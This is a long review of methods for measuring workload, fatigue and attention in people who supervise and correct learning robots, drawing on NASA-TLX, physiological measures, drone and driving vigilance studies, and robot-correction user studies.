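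The weights are more controversial than the ratings. According to *Weight watchers*, a critique of the method, consistent answers to the comparisons always give the six scales weights of 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0, so the top scale always counts for a third of the score. The operator in the example must have answered inconsistently, perhaps by choosing effort over frustration, frustration over performance, and performance over effort. If the operator had ranked the scales in the order mental demand, effort, frustration, performance, temporal demand and physical demand, the same ratings would have given a score of 56.7.

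Many researchers skip the pairwise comparisons that produce the weights. Hart (2006), in *NASA-Task Load Index (NASA-TLX); 20 Years Later*, reviewed 550 studies and found 29 that compared the raw score with the weighted one. The raw score was more sensitive in some, less in others and equally sensitive in the rest, so Hart advises that researchers can use either. NASA's own iOS app makes the comparisons optional. *Investigating the Task Load* (2025) defends the full version because the weights add information about the person, but proposes a compact form that would save participants time and frustration.

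The weights are also a problem when the robot is learning, because the sources of workload can change during the session. An operator who corrects the robot constantly might choose physical demand over mental demand in the first half hour and the reverse in the second. Hart and Staveland found that weights for the same task stayed much the same when people repeated the comparisons, except that frustration mattered less as people improved. But their tasks didn't change the way a learning robot's behavior does.

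### Four robot studies and their scales

*DexDirect* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of recording demonstrations with a robot arm and a many-jointed hand. With DexDirect, the operator drags the arm by a handle with one hand while a webcam tracks the fingers of the other. TeleDex uses a handheld phone to direct the arm, and AnyTeleop tracks the operator's movements by camera. Ten people new to all three interfaces used each one for five tasks, such as pulling out a USB plug.

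The mean raw score was 2.01 for DexDirect, 3.08 for TeleDex and 3.81 for AnyTeleop, and DexDirect's advantage over both was statistically significant. Mental demand was 1.77 with DexDirect and 3.19 with TeleDex. Physical demand was highest with DexDirect, at 3.23, compared with 2.72 for TeleDex and 2.62 for AnyTeleop. Participants had only two or three minutes for each task, or 11 minutes of timed work per interface. Dragging an arm could become much more burdensome after an hour, when muscle fatigue sets in.

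He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Gaze-Assisted Supervisory Control for Lunar Robotic Arm Teleoperation Under Concurrent Monitoring*, had sixteen people in virtual-reality headsets move rocks with a simulated arm on the Moon. In one mode, participants steered the arm with a joystick. In the other, they looked at a rock or a destination and pressed a button, and the arm did the rest. The mean raw score was 32.54 out of 100 with the joystick and 18.26 with gaze control.

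Participants gave one set of ratings for each mode after finishing all 12 trials. They had moved 18 rocks in each mode, at an average of 47.65 seconds per rock with the joystick and 18.43 with gaze control. Recorded work therefore totaled about 14 minutes with the joystick and five and a half with gaze control. The scores may reflect this difference in duration as well as how demanding the work was at any moment.

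Capy, Kwok and colleagues (2025), in *From Canada to Japan*, asked 24 people in Canada to move a bottle with two robots, one in the same room and one in Japan. Each appointment lasted half an hour. Participants had about three minutes to complete the task with each robot, and filled in the weighted questionnaire after using each one. Overall workload didn't differ reliably between the local and remote robots. Mental demand was about 15% higher in the second session than in the first (p = 0.037).

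Capy and colleagues suggest that people might tire and need breaks if they used the system for long periods. The result is weak evidence for this because the "second session" was with the second robot, only a few minutes after the first. They also tested six scales for effects of session, robot and order. If those were 18 separate tests at the usual 5% threshold, about one would be significant by chance.

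The scores in these studies are hard to compare. Capy and colleagues call their mean score of 10.7 low but don't give the scale's range. It would be low on a scale to 100, but slightly above the middle on a scale to 20. Kim and colleagues don't state the range of their adapted scale either. *COBALT* (Agarwal, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026), in which people controlled simulated arms with phones, headsets, 3D mice and keyboards, used ratings from 1 to 20 and reversed the performance scale, so that a high number means success. Hart and Staveland had warned that people could confuse the two directions. Scores can differ even when the scales are identical. In Hart and Staveland's tests, ratings on a computer averaged seven points higher than ratings on paper.

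### What a single score can miss

People rate their workload after the fact, and Hart and Staveland acknowledge that only the most recent experience is directly accessible in memory. An operator who fills in the form after two hours may mostly be rating the last few minutes. Even if the operator remembered everything, a single rating for the whole session would hide changes in workload. If workload was 80 for the first half hour and 35 for the next ninety minutes, the average would be about 46, a level the operator never experienced.

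Researchers could collect the six NASA-TLX ratings more often during a session. The ratings take less than a minute, and Hart and Staveland suggest spoken ratings where people can't stop to mark a form. A robot operator could give them while the scene resets. But each pause also gives the operator a short break, and Hart notes that people's ratings of a task depend partly on what they did just before, so a moderately demanding stretch might feel easy after a frantic half hour of corrections.

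Ratings can also differ from measured performance. In the lunar study, participants placed 93.8% of rocks correctly with the joystick and 87.5% with gaze control when the target was small, but on average they rated their own performance better with gaze control. Those ratings may still have been right, because they also covered the large targets, where gaze control was more accurate. In the Canada–Japan study, 96% of participants completed the task with the local robot and 75% with the remote one, but workload was about the same.

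Hart replies that workload ratings and performance should both be measured because they can diverge, since someone may perform well only under unacceptable strain. This is a good defense of the questionnaire as a measure of strain, but it also means that a low score doesn't show that an operator's corrections are good.

A low score may also conceal boredom. The low end of the frustration scale includes feeling "relaxed and complacent", which is how an operator might feel just before missing a failure. But Hart cites work in which people found seemingly undemanding vigilance tasks extremely taxing because they were boring, so boredom can raise or lower the score. None of the six scales measures fatigue or sleepiness, and an exhausted operator could honestly rate an easy task as easy. Researchers need separate questions to measure fatigue and sleepiness.

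There is also no agreed score at which an operator should stop. Hart calls this threshold the "redline" and thought in 2006 that researchers were far from finding one that would apply across different tasks.

### Reaction-time probes

A probe is a small extra task that researchers use to estimate how alert someone is. The best known is the psychomotor vigilance test. For ten minutes, a person watches a display and presses a button whenever a counter appears, which happens at random intervals of 2 to 10 seconds. Researchers usually count responses slower than half a second as lapses. Practice hardly changes the results, so people can take the test repeatedly. Many experiments have shown that lapses become more frequent the longer people go without sleep, which makes the test a well-validated measure of sleepiness. It is less clear how well the test measures the mental fatigue of a long session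 in someone who has slept normally.

The test requires the operator's eyes and a hand, so they can't take it while supervising a robot. A laboratory could give it before and after a session, or use a shorter version during breaks. But switching tasks may make the operator more alert, and the test would then underestimate how inattentive they had been a few minutes earlier.

Researchers can avoid this by adding a simpler probe to the work. In some of the lunar trials, participants heard an alert every 8 to 15 seconds and answered it by pressing a button on the controller. They took about 1.42 seconds to acknowledge a routine alert with either the joystick or gaze control. When they had to choose the right button for one of two emergencies, they took 1.67 seconds with the joystick and 1.54 with gaze control. He and colleagues found no reliable difference between the two modes in speed or accuracy,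 even though the workload scores were 14 points apart.

With large targets, the emergency alerts made participants slower at the main task of moving rocks, by 20% with the joystick and 7% with gaze control, compared with trials without alerts. Participants seem to have kept up with the alerts by letting the main task slow down. A robot operator might instead neglect the probe during a difficult correction, so researchers need to record performance on both tasks.

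Probes also have practical drawbacks. Pressing a button can disturb a correction if the operator is guiding the robot arm with the same hand. A spoken answer avoids this, but takes longer and is harder to time. An operator can hear a tone while looking away from the robot, so a response doesn't show that they were watching it. A tone every few seconds may also relieve the monotony that the experiment is supposed to study.

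### Eye closure and gaze

The usual eye measure of drowsiness is PERCLOS, the percentage of time that the eyelids cover at least 80% of the pupil, typically calculated over a minute or more. It reflects slow, drooping closures more than ordinary blinks. In experiments with sleep-deprived people, PERCLOS tends to rise along with lapses on the psychomotor vigilance test. It is a poor measure of mind wandering because a daydreaming operator's eyes are usually open. Camera systems may also misclassify lowered eyelids as drowsiness when the operator looks down at a workbench, and they can fail to detect the eyes when the operator's head turns.

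An eye tracker records where people look, which can show how they divide their attention. In the lunar study, participants moved their gaze between the rock, the gripper and the platform 50 times a minute with the joystick and 28 times with gaze control. With gaze control, they watched the gripper only 8% of the time, compared with 32% with the joystick, and looked at the platform more. This makes sense because they no longer had to guide the gripper. He and colleagues caution that this shift doesn't by itself show that mental workload fell.

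*Attune* (Zhou, Hong and Porfirio, 2026) studied why operators look where they do. Twelve novices watched eight minutes of recorded video of two robots doing separate tasks, with three camera views for each. A tracker recorded their gaze 60 times a second. The system then replayed some of their shifts between views, and they explained why they had left one view for the other.

Zhou and colleagues also calculated how strongly each robot activity attracted attention by dividing its share of gaze shifts from one robot to the other by its share of the session. If grasping took 10% of the time but drew 20% of the shifts, it would score 2. Fine gripper movements scored above 1, while idling and driving scored below 1. One participant described getting bored when a robot was stuck, then paying attention again when it seemed to find a new object. An operator with that habit could be slow to notice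 a stalled arm.

The participants' explanations are less reliable than the gaze records. One participant couldn't tell whether the replay had helped recover a real memory or had created a false one. To keep participants focused, Zhou and colleagues had also told them all to talk to the robots during the video, which may have changed where they looked. Since the session lasted only eight minutes, the study can't show how gaze changes as people tire.

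Looking at a failure does not guarantee a quick response, since people can become slower to respond even after their eyes reach a signal. Researchers in some drone experiments have judged attention from video of the operator, which has the same limitation.

Eye tracking is easiest when people sit in front of a screen, as they did for Attune. An operator beside a real robot looks back and forth between the arm, the parts and the controls, and may need to wear a tracker. The tracker that He and colleagues used was built into a headset, and they recalibrated it halfway through the 12 trials. Their simulator also supplied the exact position of every object. With a real robot, researchers would have to use camera images to work out what the operator was looking at, while both the operator's head and the robot were moving.

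### Pupil size

Pupils widen with mental effort, typically by half a millimeter or less. He and colleagues describe an experiment with a simulated Canadarm2, the robot arm on the International Space Station, in which time pressure increased pupil activity and lengthened the longest fixations. A communication delay shortened the average fixation and made eye movements more frequent. These eye measures also correlated with task scores, which is evidence that they can track workload in people controlling a robot.

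Light affects pupil size far more than effort does, so turning from a dark gripper to a white table can hide the effect of a difficult decision. Pupils also look narrower when the camera sees them from the side. Drowsiness tends to make pupils smaller and less steady, so a small pupil late in a session could mean the robot needs less help or the operator is struggling to stay awake. Researchers would have to keep the lighting constant and compare moments when the operator was looking at the same thing.

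### Heart-rate variability

The time between heartbeats varies slightly, and this heart-rate variability usually decreases during demanding mental work. A chest strap can record it for hours while leaving the operator's hands free. Researchers have found the measure more dependable for telling rest from hard work than for ranking tasks of similar difficulty. Most analyses need a few minutes of heartbeats, so they can't reveal a two-second lapse.

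Heart-rate variability often increases again as a long task goes on. This could be a sign of fatigue, but the operator may also have relaxed or stopped trying so hard. Speech, breathing, posture and arm movements also affect the heart. If an operator stands up to move a leader arm, heart-rate variability will change even if the correction takes no mental effort. A fairer comparison would use quiet periods from early and late in the session, when the operator is only watching.

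### EEG

Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. During long tasks, the slow theta (about 4 to 8 cycles per second) and alpha (about 8 to 12) rhythms often grow stronger, and performance tends to get worse. Because EEG responds within a fraction of a second, it is the most plausible of these bodily measures for detecting brief lapses.

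Interpreting the signal is harder. Theta over the front of the head also increases when people work hard at a memory task, so a stronger rhythm could indicate either effort or fatigue. Software that detects fatigue in one person is often less accurate on someone else, or on the same person on another day, and may need new calibration data each time.

Movement is a serious problem for EEG. The eyes, jaw and neck produce electrical signals that can be much larger than the brain's, and a shifting cable adds more noise. Filters remove some of it, but the recording is likely to be worst during interventions, when the operator's hands and head are moving. EEG works better while the operator is only watching, so it would be useful for studying delayed takeovers but much less useful for studying clumsy corrections.

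### The share of time an operator is busy

A laboratory can estimate how busy an operator is from the robot's log, without attaching any sensors. If the log shows 12 minutes of interventions and 8 minutes of scene resets in an hour, the operator was busy for 20 minutes, or 33% of the time. Researchers who study air traffic controllers and other supervisors often use the rule of thumb that performance is likely to suffer above about 70%, but this percentage measures workload, not fatigue.

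Hand and head movements don't interfere with the log, but the laboratory has to decide whether watching counts as being busy. If it does, a conscientious operator is busy nearly all the time. If it doesn't, the figure, like the intervention rate, leaves out the strain of watching and falls when the operator overlooks failures. Researchers could check for overlooked failures by going through the recordings and counting those that the operator didn't correct.

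## Simulator and bench experiments with drones, vehicles and robot arms

Supervising a drone is much like watching a robot that has nearly finished learning. In both cases, the machine operates on its own while a person waits for the rare moment when they have to act. Drone shifts can last up to 12 hours, according to MIT News. MIT researchers have studied this work in four-hour simulations, which are much longer than most laboratory monitoring sessions.

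### Four hours with almost nothing to do

Christin Hart (not the Hart who helped design NASA-TLX) tested 39 people in *Assessing the Impact of Low Workload in Supervisory Control* (2010) and got usable data from 30. Each person supervised four simulated vehicles that searched an area for targets, tracked them and destroyed the hostile ones. The vehicles steered themselves. The operator labeled each target that a vehicle found, approved missile launches, answered messages and reviewed new schedules, which the software proposed every 10, 20 or 30 minutes depending on the group. Only four targets appeared during the four-hour session, one at the start of each hour.

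Participants sat three to a room, each with a separate mission. They had snacks, magazines and a second screen with internet access, and could use their own books and phones. Hart filmed them and sorted their time into three states. Attention was "directed" when a person watched or used the mission display and did nothing else, "divided" when they kept their eyes on it while doing something else, such as eating or talking, and "distracted" when they ignored it. On average, participants spent 34% of the time directed, 22% divided and 44% distracted. Directed attention fell in the second and third hours, then leveled off. Since a camera can't detect daydreaming, the true level of attention may have been lower.

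The mission's required tasks took up 1.87% of the time, or about four and a half minutes in four hours. Participants worked for 11.4% of the time, about 27 minutes, because they kept adding searches and revising schedules when nothing required it. Hart meant to compare three levels of workload, but the required work differed by only two minutes between the busiest and least busy groups, and total work did not differ reliably.

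This weakens one of Hart's main conclusions, that low workload doesn't sharply reduce performance. Some theories predict that people do best at moderate load. Hart concedes in the results chapter that the experiment could neither confirm nor refute this, since all three groups ended up about equally busy. Hart also compared the scores with those from an earlier ten-minute experiment on the same simulator, in which people were busy 30% to 70% of the time. The four-hour sessions produced both the best and the worst results. More than a third of participants destroyed every hostile target, which nobody did in the busier experiment, but five destroyed none. A perfect score was easier to get in the long version, which had only two hostile targets instead of five.

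People who did more of the extra work found and destroyed targets faster, but their vehicles tracked targets less well. In Hart's regression, each additional percentage point of busy time went with 0.64 points less tracking, while each additional point of directed attention went with 0.13 points more. The software tracked targets automatically, and Hart's explanation is that people kept interrupting it. People could also have stepped in because the tracking was already going badly.

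A bored robot operator might behave the same way. HIL-SERL operators are supposed to make brief corrections and otherwise let the robot explore, but someone who has watched twenty good attempts in a row may take the controls to have something to do. In the robot's log, this would look like any other intervention. Boredom could therefore raise the intervention rate late in a session, whereas a lapse of attention would lower it.

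### Distraction among the best performers

Hart ranked participants by how quickly and completely they found and destroyed targets. The top eight divided their time very differently:

| Rank | Directed | Divided | Distracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 13% | 12% |
| 2 | 45% | 18% | 37% |
| 3 | 51% | 26% | 23% |
| 4 | 31% | 26% | 43% |
| 5 | 56% | 9% | 35% |
| 6 | 21% | 9% | 70% |
| 7 | 17% | 15% | 69% |
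| 8 | 41% | 23% | 36% |

The winner watched the mission for most of the four hours and hardly spoke. The runner-up spent about two hours in a political debate with someone else in the room, but looked back at his mission around 42 times an hour. Participants with more directed attention tended to perform better, but the rank correlation was only 0.37 and narrowly missed the usual 5% significance threshold (p = 0.056).

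*Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control* (Mastracchio, Cummings and colleagues, 2013) almost certainly describes the same experiment as Hart. Both accounts have a four-hour design, the same three intervals and a runner-up who kept switching his attention, but their figures differ. The 2013 abstract, which is the better-known account, reports that four of the five top performers were distracted for more than a third of the time, while Hart's table shows three. The abstract has the runner-up distracted for "almost one-third" of the time, compared with 37% in Hart. If the runner-up was below a third, the other four must have been above it, including the winner, but Hart puts the winner at 12%.

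Mkrtchyan, Macbeth and colleagues give a third version in *Using Variable-Rate Alerting to Counter Boredom in Human Supervisory Control*, describing the runner-up as 37% directed and 45% distracted. They seem to have swapped Hart's two figures. The thesis gives the fullest breakdown, so its numbers are safer to use. In all three accounts, someone could be distracted for much of the session and still do very well.

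The runner-up's strategy worked because looking away from the simulator did little harm. A window opened by itself when a vehicle found a target, messages came with a tone, and a vehicle took almost an hour to cross the map. An operator who glanced at a robot arm 42 times an hour, or about once every 86 seconds, would see roughly one in nine of its ten-second attempts.

In the experiment by Mkrtchyan and colleagues, nine MIT students used a similar version of the simulator for two four-hour sessions each and were distracted for only 12% of the time, so 44% is not typical for everyone.

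### Whether responses slowed

According to the abstract by Mastracchio and colleagues, reaction times to the system's prompts "generally decreased" over the four hours, as did directed attention. Taken literally, this means people responded faster while paying less attention. Hart's thesis can't confirm or rule this out, because it gives hourly figures for attention but not for reaction times. It does show that people with more required work took longer to answer messages and to create the searches they were asked for.

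The literal reading is plausible. Most participants had practiced on the simulator for less than two hours, so they were probably still getting quicker at using it. A tone or a blinking button can also get the attention of someone who is reading a book. In that case, faster answers to prompts would be weak evidence of how quickly the same person would notice a problem without a prompt.

Performance did decline in another four-hour drone simulation, starting after 15 minutes and leveling off by 45, whether the workload was high or low. This resembles classic laboratory vigilance experiments, where most of the decline comes in the first half hour. In Hart's experiment, however, directed attention kept falling into the third hour. The two results are compatible because one concerns how well people did the task and the other whether they were looking at it. An operator's detection could reach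 its low point within the first hour while their willingness to keep watching continues to fall.

These simulations also bear on Hancock's argument that psychologists create the decline in vigilance by giving people dull, artificial displays to watch. *Vigilance and Automation* (Wohleber, 2019) contrasts this with the view of Warm and colleagues that automation itself makes a decline more likely, however good the display, because people then monitor something they used to control. Warm's group also found a decline in vigilance in a drone task. When a robot learns, its operator moves from controlling to monitoring gradually, within one session.

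### Watching the road in an automated car

In *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles* (2018), Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton had people watch for road hazards for 40 minutes in a simulated automated car. As the drive went on, participants detected far fewer hazards and took longer to respond to those they detected, so they weren't simply slowing down to be more accurate. They also rated the task as demanding and stressful, although the car did all the driving.

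The same researchers then tested 60 licensed drivers. According to Rice University, where DeLucia works, participants had to distinguish cars that had stopped safely from hazards, which were cars that had stopped dangerously at intersections or were intruding into the driver's lane. Their accuracy dropped by 7% to 21% over 40 minutes. Even in the first ten minutes, they detected at most about 88% of the hazards.

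The MIT participants could do well while ignoring their screens for long periods, but these drivers did worse even though their only job was to watch. This is most likely because the drone simulator alerted participants to most of the events that needed a response, while the drivers had to find every hazard themselves. Robot operators, like the drivers, usually have to find problems themselves. Judging whether a car has stopped too far into an intersection is also quite similar to judging whether a part is lined up with its slot.

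The experiments cover noticing a hazard but not dealing with it, which is also part of the operator's job. Greenlee and colleagues told the 60 drivers that they would not need to steer or brake. The simulated car also never learned to recognize the hazards it missed.

### Automation complacency

DeLucia suggests that drivers may become complacent as they get used to the car doing the driving. Complacency here means checking an automated system less often than its reliability warrants. It differs from the vigilance decrement because it depends on what a person has come to expect of the machine rather than directly on how long they have been working.

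Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh demonstrated complacency in 1993 with a flight simulator. People steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated system monitored the engines. They missed many more of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant than when it alternated between high and low. They caught most of the failures when monitoring the engines was their only task. People seem to become complacent when they have other things to do and have had no recent reason to worry about the automation.

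If a robot arm that is still learning has picked up a memory card correctly fifty times in a row, the operator can reasonably look away during the grasp and watch the insertion more closely. But a policy update can make the robot worse at a step it used to do reliably, and the operator may not be watching when it makes a mistake. Some of what looks like complacency is therefore a reasonable choice that occasionally leads to a missed error. To distinguish it from real complacency, researchers would need to work out how often an ideal operator should look at each stage of the task.

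Complacency also differs from the growing caution that signal detection studies often find. A cautious operator sees the wobble and waits for more evidence, while a complacent one isn't looking, so an eye tracker could help tell them apart. Breaks could help separate complacency from fatigue, because an operator who missed failures through fatigue should catch more of them after a rest, while a complacent operator will probably still trust the robot just as much.

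### Active and passive fatigue

Constant work and constant monitoring can both tire people, but with different effects. In 2001 Desmond and Hancock distinguished active fatigue, which comes from making continual adjustments, from passive fatigue, which comes from monitoring with little to do.

Saxby and colleagues (2013) used a driving simulator to produce active fatigue by making some participants keep correcting for gusts of wind, and passive fatigue by putting others in a fully automated car. Participants who corrected for wind became distressed and felt overloaded, but tried harder to cope. Those in the automated car lost interest in the task. Only passive fatigue made people slower to brake and steer in an emergency, and it also made them more likely to crash. It had no effect on a separate measure of how well they controlled the car.

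If the same is true of robot supervision, passive fatigue will delay takeovers more than it harms the corrections that follow. The resource-control theory of vigilance also suggests this. The comparison has limits because guiding a robot's gripper into a slot, unlike keeping a car in its lane, is not a practiced skill. A mild loss of precision that makes no difference on a wide road could make an insertion fail.

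A robot operator may also experience both kinds of fatigue in the same session. Early on, when the operator controls the robot at least half of the time, the work resembles driving in gusts of wind. Later, as the robot improves, the work is more like sitting in the automated car. Saxby and colleagues induced only one kind of fatigue in each participant, so their results can't show whether a dull hour is worse after an hour of hard corrections or comes as a rest.

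*Modeling human attention and performance in automated environments with low task loading*, an MIT dissertation, presents a computer model of how task load, attention and performance change during long periods of monitoring. Lower attention was associated with worse responses to emergencies, especially when the task was hard. In robot supervision, an inattentive operator might therefore free a jammed arm without trouble but fail to save a part slipping out of the gripper.

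### Takeovers with and without a warning

Many experiments measure how quickly drivers take over from automated cars, but most start timing when the car asks for help. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles and defined takeover time as the interval between the car's request and the driver's first conscious input. Researchers usually identify that input as the moment the steering wheel turns more than 2 degrees or the brake pedal moves more than 10%.

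In an earlier analysis of 520 cases that Liang and colleagues cite, the average takeover time was 2.72 seconds, but the averages of individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Within studies, a few drivers usually take much longer than the rest, so the average underestimates how much time a slow driver needs.

The takeover delay of a robot operator starts earlier, at the first visible sign of trouble, and has three parts:

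takeover delay = time to notice + time to decide + time to act

An alert from the machine largely removes the time needed to notice a problem, which is the part of the delay that inattention is most likely to lengthen. Suppose a fresh operator needs 1.5 seconds to notice that a card is tilting, half a second to decide that it won't correct itself and one second to move the knob, for a delay of 3 seconds. If fatigue doubles only the time to notice, the delay increases to 4.5 seconds. An experiment that sounded an alarm at the first tilt would record about 1.5 seconds for both fresh and tired operators, and researchers might conclude that fatigue had no effect.

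Without a warning, an operator may also never respond to a failure. A missed failure has no takeover time, so it is left out of the average. If a tired operator responds to seven failures in the usual 3 seconds and misses three others, the average takeover time is still 3 seconds. So researchers need to report misses alongside takeover times, or count each miss as a takeover time at least as long as the failure lasted.

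Prompted takeovers are still useful for studying the other two parts. Liang and colleagues describe an experiment by Körber and colleagues in which young drivers who weren't on the phone took over in 2.58 seconds in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in heavy traffic. A phone conversation added less than 0.2 seconds in either case. Once the car had alerted them, drivers seem to have needed extra time mostly to work out what was happening around them. A cluttered workbench could slow a robot operator in a similar way.

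Liang and colleagues cite evidence that drivers respond faster when they have little time before the automation gives up control, but tend to overreact. With more time, they respond more slowly but drive better afterward. This benefit has a limit, because drivers may treat a very early takeover request as a false alarm.

Robot operators who have to notice problems themselves have no fixed amount of time to correct them, because any delay in noticing leaves less time to act. An operator who sees the tilt late may grab the knob at once and push too hard. A lapse of attention could therefore cause both a late takeover and a poor correction, even if the operator's manual skill is unaffected. Researchers who compare corrections from early and late in a session should match them by how far the failure had progressed at the takeover. Otherwise they may mistake the effects of a late takeover for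 a loss of skill.

### The first seconds of control

Because takeover speed is a poor guide to takeover quality, some researchers have tried to predict quality directly. In *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that neither reaction time nor eyes on the road predicts well how a driver will control the car just after a handover. Even with several physiological measures, an earlier system they describe achieved an F1 score of only 64% when classifying the first three seconds of control as good or bad. A score of 100% would mean no missed cases and no false alarms.

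Sun and colleagues built a simulated driver with three human limitations. The first is that it misjudges distances, with an error that grows with distance up to a maximum. It is also especially averse to objects that are approaching fast. Finally, it acts late, so that the car carries out at time t the action that the driver chose at an earlier time:

executed action(t) = chosen action(t − delay)

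As a real driver steers and brakes, the program keeps adjusting its estimates of these limitations to fit that driver's behavior. In a test with 41 drivers, the adjustable model caught more of the dangerous takeovers, and caught them earlier, than a fixed version did. Its estimates also changed along with the drivers' eye movements, which is some evidence that the estimates reflected the drivers' mental state.

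Two of the three limitations have clear equivalents in robot supervision. A tired operator might misjudge the gap between a card and its slot, or react late to the arm's motion and overshoot. Sun and colleagues cite earlier work linking high fatigue to more uncertain perception. The third limitation, aversion to approaching objects, matters less when the operator is watching an arm move slowly toward a circuit board. With suitable changes, a model like this could distinguish imprecise corrections from delayed ones using the record of an operator's knob movements, without sensors on the body. It would first need testing over hours, because the original was built for the few seconds after a handover.

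An operator's mistakes also have different consequences from a driver's. An operator can often hold the arm still and think, whereas a car keeps moving while the driver decides what to do. But an operator's clumsy corrections go into the robot's training data, so they can have effects long after the moment has passed, unlike a swerve that ends once the car is back in its lane.

### Fatigue at the bench

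Bench experiments can include the physical side of working with robots, which most simulators leave out. In a 2021 experiment, sixteen people, half of them women, polished metal together with a UR10, a common industrial robot arm. Their mental fatigue and the amount of help from the robot varied. More help improved the polishing, but it also made people less engaged and less attentive to the task, judging by their own ratings and their heart-rate variability.

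These participants were doing physical work on the same piece of metal as the robot, and their attention still decreased as the robot did more. Having nothing to do with their hands may therefore not be the only reason people stopped paying attention in the drone and driving experiments. A robot operator who rests a hand on the knob or follows along with a leader arm may be almost as likely to lose attention as a driver in an automated car. The experiment had only sixteen participants and measured attention indirectly, so the result needs repeating. It also didn't require anyone to notice that the robot was failing and take over.

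There is even less evidence on muscle fatigue. *Assessment of Physical Fatigue in Robot Teleoperation during Complex Motion Coordination Tasks*, by Mbanisi, Valiton and colleagues, describes a planned study but reports no results. Ten beginners would control a two-armed nursing robot through three interfaces: a motion-capture system that copies the operator's movements, a desktop device that lets the operator feel forces, and a gamepad. They would do a set of laundry tasks and a set of grocery tasks with each interface. Sensors on the skin would record the electrical activity of their arm muscles, and they would rate their own discomfort.

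As a muscle tires, its electrical signal shifts toward lower frequencies. One of the planned measures uses this directly. If P(f) is the strength of the signal at frequency f, then:

fatigue index = ∫ f⁻¹P(f) df / ∫ f⁵P(f) df

The numerator gives more weight to low frequencies and the denominator to high ones, so the index rises as the signal shifts toward lower frequencies. A second measure tracks the average frequency from moment to moment, which suits moving arms better. The third is a simple model in which fatigue builds with effort and fades with rest, at rates that differ from person to person.

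Mbanisi and colleagues planned rests between sessions so that fatigue would not carry over from one interface to the next. The rests make the interfaces easier to compare, but they remove the buildup of fatigue that matters in a long session. Their participants would also control the robot continuously, while the operator of a learning robot controls it in bursts.

The third measure can give a rough idea of how those bursts would affect muscle fatigue. Suppose muscle fatigue is a number F between 0 and 1. F rises at a rate proportional to 1 − F while the operator controls the robot, and falls at a rate proportional to F while the operator only watches. If the two rate constants are equal and the bursts are short, F settles near the intervention rate. It would approach 0.54 if the operator controlled the robot 54% of the time, then fall toward 0.05 once the robot needed help only 5% of the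 time. Real muscles may recover more slowly than they tire, and an operator who holds up a leader arm while watching isn't resting. Still, an operator's arms could be recovering in the second hour of a session just as passive fatigue sets in.

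## User studies of people correcting learning robots

A handful of recent robotics papers record what people do when they supervise a robot that learns from them, unlike the machines in the drone and driving experiments. Another study uses a pre-recorded robot to test how experience affects when people take over. Most of these studies involve only a few operators, and none was designed to study fatigue.

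### When people take over

Teegavarapu and colleagues had eight people supervise a simulated robot arm as it learned three tasks with the HIL-SERL method. The participants already knew how to control a robot remotely. They watched one camera view of the workspace and another of the gripper, and took over with a SpaceMouse. The researchers kept the arm's starting position and the goal fixed so that it would learn faster. The 24 runs produced about 2,000 attempts and 200,000 time steps, and people controlled the arm for about 40,000 of those steps, or roughly 20%.

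An average run therefore had about 8,300 steps, or 14 minutes of robot motion at ten steps a second, a common rate for such systems. Even the end of a run thus provides little evidence about the second hour of a session.

The researchers had found that people tended to take over when progress stalled, and their rule looks for stalls in V, the estimated value of the situation, over the last k steps. Suppose k is 20 and the rule counts any gain below 0.02 as a stall. If V rises from 0.40 to 0.50 over those 20 steps, the simulated operator intervenes with a low probability, β. If V only creeps from 0.50 to 0.51, the operator intervenes with a higher probability, α. To fit the rule, the researchers tried every k from 1 to 32 and thresholds from −0.5 to 0.5, and kept the pair that best predicted real interventions. They then compared it with two alternatives on data from real operators:

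| Rule for predicting interventions | Predictions that were right | Real interventions predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Guess at random, as often as people intervene | 8.4% | 8.4% |
| The robot's latest action is poor | 11.4% | 44.9% |
| Progress has stalled | 17.5% | 60.6% |

The stall rule is the best of the three, but when it predicts an intervention it is wrong about five times in six, so people evidently let many stalls pass without intervening. The rule uses the same settings for everyone, so it can't show whether some operators are more patient than others. Under the protocol, participants were to intervene when the robot was failing or making too little progress. If the researchers told them to do this, some of the link between stalls and interventions comes from that instruction.

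Experience is one likely reason why people differ. *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (Jiang, Sikka and colleagues, 2026) describes a study at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, in which 27 people supervised a tracked robot exploring four simulated tunnels. Eleven were novices, eleven had intermediate experience and five were experienced. The researchers had recorded the robot's movements beforehand, so everyone saw the same run until they intervened. Participants could intervene once per tunnel by marking a point for the robot to drive to, which ended the run. Each tunnel had a planned failure, and the researchers measured timing from the moment the robot had been stuck there for ten seconds.

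Novices stepped in significantly earlier than the other two groups, who gave the robot more time to recover on its own. One intermediate participant waited 10 to 20 seconds because the robot sometimes freed itself in that time. An experienced participant thought after intervening that it might have been unnecessary if they had waited longer.

Jiang and colleagues then continued the simulation from each intervention to measure how much of the tunnel the robot explored. The robot explored more after help from intermediate and experienced users than after help from novices, whose interventions were no better on average than leaving it alone. In one tunnel, the robot did better without any human help. Novices nonetheless rated their confidence slightly higher than experienced users did, at 7.0 out of 10 compared with 6.8, while intermediate users averaged 4.2. Only 19 of the 27 users answered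 the confidence question.

The statistical evidence is weaker than it looks because the analysis treats the 108 interventions as independent, although each person contributed four, and only five users were experienced. Still, the study gives good reason not to read every late takeover as a sign of tiredness. An operator who is new to a robot may spend the first half hour learning which wobbles correct themselves, and so wait longer before taking over later in the session.

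Fatigue and learned patience would both delay takeovers, but they should affect different failures. An operator who has learned patience will wait when the arm is stuck against a ledge but still take over quickly when a part starts to slip, while a tired operator is likely to be slow in both cases.

### How good the corrections are

To score corrections, Teegavarapu and colleagues estimated how many steps the robot would need to finish the task after the human's action, and divided this by the number it would need after the best available action:

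suboptimality = steps left after the chosen action / steps left after the best action

A perfect action scores 1. Ordinary demonstrations by people averaged 1.91, and corrections averaged 3.16. The researchers also scored whole interventions by how much closer they brought the robot to the goal:

progress = (steps left at takeover − steps left at handback) / length of the intervention

An expert would score about 1, because each step would move the robot one step closer to the goal. People scored below 1 in 83% of interventions. In 30% of all interventions the score was negative, meaning the robot was further from the goal after the intervention than before it.

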